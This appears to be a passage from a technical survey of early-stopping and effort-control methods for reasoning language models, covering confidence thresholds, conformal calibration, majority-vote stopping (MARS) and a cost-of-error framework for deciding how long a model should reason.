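Telling a model its token limit helped little. When the limit announced to Qwen3-14B rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, its median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Asking the model to be concise and give a usable answer early worked better, raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

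Lower effort did worse on the last of the four measures, log loss. Carlon and colleagues calculated it as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right option. The loss is 2.3 when p is 10% and 9.2 when p is 0.01%. The unfinished high-effort traces had lower average losses in all eight comparisons, even though they led to fewer right answers. Between 21% and 36% of the finished lower-effort traces gave the right option a probability below 0.01%.

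By the end of a reasoning trace, the model has usually chosen an option, so it will almost certainly write that option's letter next, even if the reasoning was poor. A stopping rule that uses the letter's probability as a measure of confidence can therefore rate an answer as likely to be right just because the model has committed to it.

### Leaving the right answer

Continuing to reason can also make an answer worse. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models answer after each step of their traces. On GPQA, Qwen3 finished with the right answer 55.8% of the time. In another 22.1% of cases, it reached the right answer at an earlier step but ended with a wrong one. If every trace had stopped at its first right answer, Qwen3 would have scored 77.9% on GPQA. On AIME 2025 it would have scored 91.7% instead of 58.3%.

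No operator can use this rule, because it requires the answer key. It also credits the model for lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at five separate points would pick the right one at least once 76% of the time. Luck explains less on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers. Caldarella and colleagues also tested models that read images, and these abandoned correct answers more often on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. The usual causes were faulty logic and misreading the image, while arithmetic errors were rare.

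One rule that doesn't need the answer key is to stop once the answer has stayed the same for several steps. With the image-reading models, waiting for five unchanged answers cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two cut the average to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The rule saved tokens but recovered none of the lost right answers.

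Caldarella and colleagues also report that stopping after five unchanged answers raised the share of traces that reached a right answer but ended on a wrong one from 10.1% to 18.4%. Adding these figures to the accuracy figures implies that 76.6% of the full traces reached a right answer at some point, compared with 82.7% of the shortened ones. The figures cannot describe the same set of traces, because shortening a trace cannot add a right answer that the full trace lacked.

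Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that a model's own probabilities indicate when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this. Their method, SAGE, keeps m unfinished traces and samples 2m possible next steps for each. It ranks the extended traces by the average log-probability of their tokens, keeps the best m, and repeats until one of them reaches the end of its reasoning.

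An earlier version of SAGE, which searched token by token, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 100 MATH-500 problems from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. In the highest-ranked traces, when the end-of-reasoning marker appeared among the candidate continuations, it was usually ranked first.

This is good evidence that the model's probabilities contain information about when to stop. It does not isolate the effect of stopping, because the search also picks better steps along the way. The search also uses a lot of compute. With m = 2, SAGE samples eight steps for every two it keeps, and the response lengths don't include the discarded steps. Searching for probable text does not always help. Beam search also keeps the most probable unfinished traces, but Agarwal and colleagues found that R1 and QwQ-32B became less accurate as it kept more of them.

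Huang and colleagues train the model on the results of the search so that it doesn't have to search at every question. In reinforcement learning, they used SAGE for two of the eight traces per question. Qwen3-8B's average response on AIME 2025 fell from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, while accuracy went from 67.3% to 66.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the same accuracy with 13,981 tokens. A model trained this way can stop at a different point on each question without an outside rule, though the tests covered small open models and mostly mathematics.

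A search can also stop when a second model's scores for the reasoning steps peak, as in *Reasoning Is Not a Race* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). In mathematics, this beat both a search that used the scores without stopping early and methods that did not use the scores.

### Stopping on confidence

The simplest confidence rule stops reasoning when the model gives its provisional answer a high enough probability. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested such a rule on five models and five benchmarks. With a threshold of 95%, the answer was wrong at 44% of the stops. A rule that waited for three identical answers in a row was wrong at 64% of its stops. These figures overstate the harm from stopping, because the model would have answered some of the questions wrong however long it reasoned.

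*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) describes a case in which stopping on confidence alone could have produced a wrong answer. At the third step, a model gave the answer 998 with 91% confidence. At a later step it corrected an omission and changed the answer to 1997/2, which was right. The paper's proposed method requires an answer to persist over several steps as well as to have high confidence.

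Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, instead track how confidence changes during the trace. They report that their method, CoDE-Stop, uses 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, with a better balance of accuracy and cost than earlier methods. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping methods on the same traces and found much weaker results for it. These are some of the accuracies for Qwen3.5-9B, in percent:

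| Method | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 51.3 | 35.6 | 58.7 |
| CoDE-Stop | 59.0 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| DEER (stops at high confidence) | 74.0 | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 84.1 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| Full reasoning | 82.1 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| Best limit chosen in hindsight | 89.1 | 62.4 | 74.3 |

Statistical Early Exit, which monitors the model's uncertainty, preserved accuracy but saved few tokens. Methods that saved more tokens usually lost accuracy, and no method was consistently the best. On the factual questions, CoDE-Stop and DEER removed all the benefit of reasoning. The last row again benefits from luck, because it counts a question as solved if any of twelve limits gives the right answer.

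These methods have particular trouble with programming because they judge confidence from the first few tokens of a provisional answer, and a program's first 20 tokens are mostly imports and function headings. The model can be very confident about those before it has solved the problem.

A 95% threshold also doesn't mean a 5% error rate. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, let the operator choose a tolerable error rate and then find the threshold that meets it:

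1. The operator runs the model on validation questions with known answers, and the software records its answer and confidence at each step.
2. For each possible threshold, the software calculates the share of questions on which the rule would have stopped with a wrong answer. It adds a correction because the validation set is small.
3. Among the thresholds that keep the corrected share within the tolerance, it picks the one that wastes the fewest tokens.

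A second, lower threshold rises as the model uses tokens. If the model's confidence is below this threshold, the software gives up on the question. Without this rule, a model can use its full token budget on every problem it can't solve.

With 50 validation questions from AIME, Qwen3-8B's error rate on new questions generally stayed within the tolerance. Without the correction, many runs exceeded it. The method worked less well when the validation traces were shorter than the traces it was later used on. The lower threshold was then more likely to stop the model on questions it would have solved.

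This method comes closest of those here to allowing for stakes, because an operator could set a tolerance of 1% for medical questions and 10% for trivia, with a separate validation set for each. A single tolerance for mixed questions protects high-stakes questions much less because it limits only the average error rate. If 50 of 1,000 questions are about drug doses, a 2% tolerance allows 20 errors, all of which could be about doses.

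### Watching the vote

A system that runs many traces for a majority vote can stop when the result is unlikely to change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, do this in four steps:

1. The software runs 16 traces to the end. From these it learns to estimate how likely an unfinished trace is to change its answer, given its position, its confidence and how often its answer has already changed.
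2. It starts the other traces and takes a provisional answer from each every 2,048 tokens.
3. For each rival answer, it calculates how much of the leader's advantage would disappear if every trace that changed its answer switched to that rival.
4. It stops if the lead is at least that large against every rival, including an answer that no trace has given yet.

When a trace switches from the leader to the rival, the lead falls by two votes. When a trace switches from a third answer to the rival, the lead falls by one vote. A trace that switches away from the rival increases the lead by at least one vote.

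Suppose 100 traces are unfinished, with 60 for answer A, 30 for B and 10 for others. If the chances of switching are 10%, 20% and 50% respectively, the expected loss against B is

2 × 60 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.2 = 11 votes

A leads B by 30, so the software can stop. If A's supporters had a 30% chance of switching, the expected loss would be 35 votes, so the software would continue.

Chen and colleagues prove that a stricter version returns the same answer as the full vote with any chosen probability. The proof requires exact switching probabilities and traces that switch independently. It also requires an extra margin, which in this example is 39 votes for a 5% risk, so A would need a lead of 50 and the software would continue. The practical version omits the margin and reduces the worst-case loss by a factor estimated from the 16 finished traces.

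In tests with 512 traces per question on three mathematics competitions, the practical version of MARS used 25% to 47% fewer tokens than full voting, and accuracy changed by less than one point. It saved least on HMMT, generally the hardest of the three for these models, because the votes there took longer to settle. MARS therefore uses more computation on hard questions without a separate measure of difficulty. It also preserves the split in the vote, which the first-finish rule discards.

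A stable majority answer can still be wrong, so stability alone is not enough reason to stop. Chen and colleagues tested Parallel-Probe, which stops when the leading answer has stayed the same for a set number of checks. With that number set to three, the method cut an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HMMT from 70.0% to 34.6%. On one question, 89% of the traces first gave the same wrong answer, and the right answer overtook it only much later. Parallel-Probe also drops traces that keep disagreeing with the majority, so early stopping may not explain the whole loss.

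MARS guarantees only agreement with the full vote, so when most traces share a mistake, it returns that mistake sooner. It can also still use many tokens, because its savings are relative to a very large vote. After a 47% saving on 512 traces, it has used about as many tokens as 270 full traces.

MARS also needs answers that a program can compare. For computer programs and research reports, Wang, Du and colleagues (*Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, 2025) average the next-token scores from several traces and generate a single answer from the result. This raised one model's success rate on hard programming problems by 8.3 points, but it produces no vote for MARS to monitor.

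### Choosing a method or an effort level in advance

An operator can also choose a method before any question arrives. In their December 2025 study, Agarwal and colleagues give this advice:

| Type of model | Large computing budget | Small computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | Majority vote over many traces | First of many traces to finish |
| Long-horizon | Majority vote over many traces | One trace |
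| No special training for reasoning | Majority vote over many traces | First of many traces to finish |

The advice is the same for easy and hard questions. If it is sound, using one method for everything is not in itself a mistake, and the main decision is how much compute to use. But for several models, the labels are based on small differences. Starting many traces also usually takes more tokens than running one, so the first-finish advice suits an operator who is short of time better than one who is short of money.

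Effort settings let the developer choose a level, and the model adjusts its reasoning within that level. Claude can still reason longer about a harder problem at the same level. The gpt-oss models default to medium effort, and Carlon and colleagues note that no level has a target length. Developers can match the level to the stakes, so a pharmacy could run all its medical questions at high effort. High effort also made gpt-oss-120b's responses safer when harm was hard to spot.

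### The cost of an error

Premise 5 is therefore false for difficulty, since several rules give hard questions more time. It is mostly true for stakes, because none of the methods above estimates how serious an error on a particular question would be. The operator has to supply that information.

Carlon and colleagues connect their experiments to rational metareasoning, the study of how a system should decide whether further computation is worth its cost. For a reasoning model, the basic rule is to continue while

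Δp × L > c

where Δp is the expected increase in the probability of a right answer, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of the extra reasoning, including any cost of delay. Suppose another $0.10 of reasoning would raise accuracy from 90% to 92%. The gain is worth 0.02 × L, so the reasoning pays only if an error costs more than $5.

The accuracy figures for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro show how the break-even point rises. The table uses Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, far more than a model of Qwen3-14B's size would normally cost. It also assumes that every trace uses all the extra tokens, so the amounts are upper limits:

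| Change in token limit | Change in accuracy | Extra cost | Pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 512 | 50.4% to 60.0% | $0.02 | $0.21 |
| 512 to 2,048 | 60.0% to 70.8% | $0.06 | $0.57 |
| 2,048 to 8,192 | 70.8% to 76.6% | $0.25 | $4.24 |

Even the last increase would be worthwhile for almost any question about health or money. The price of tokens is rarely a good reason to stop reasoning on such questions, though delay may be.

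Suppose a model is equally accurate on two questions. One asks who directed a film, and a wrong answer costs the user about $0.50 in wasted time. The other asks for a drug dose, and a wrong answer costs $10,000 on average. If another $0.10 of reasoning raises accuracy on both from 90% to 92%, it is worth $0.01 for the film and $200 for the dose. A rule that ignores stakes must treat the two questions alike. If it stops, it leaves a 10% error rate, which is acceptable for the film but not for the dose. If it continues, it spends nine cents more on the film question than the added accuracy is worth.

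The hardest quantity to estimate is Δp, the chance that more reasoning will turn a wrong answer into a right one minus the chance that it will do the reverse. Confidence is at best an estimate of the chance that the current answer is right. Two answers can each have a 90% chance of being right even though further checking would fix most errors in one case and none in the other.

Extra time often fails to correct a wrong start. Carlon and colleagues took unfinished Qwen traces that had led to wrong answers. Depending on the test, the model was right 20% to 30% of the time when it had to answer at once, and 27% to 38% of the time when it could continue at length. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations kept the original wrong answer.

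Δp can also be negative, such as when a model is about to abandon a correct answer. Higher stakes then strengthen the case for stopping, and a policy of always reasoning longer about dangerous questions would make answers worse in these cases.

Measuring small gains takes a lot of data. To distinguish 90% from 92% by two standard errors, an operator would need about 1,600 questions at each setting, or fewer if both settings answered the same ones. Many safety tests have only a few hundred questions. Even with enough questions, the result would be an average, and the gain on an individual question could be very different.

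When an error is very costly, more reasoning may not be the best use of money. At 92% accuracy, the expected loss on the dose question is still $800. If a pharmacist could catch most of the errors for $20 a question, that check would be worth far more than the extra reasoning. The lower threshold in *Conformal Thinking* could help decide which questions to send, because it flags questions where the model's confidence fails to rise. It would miss confident wrong answers, so an operator with losses this large would have to send every dose question to the pharmacist.
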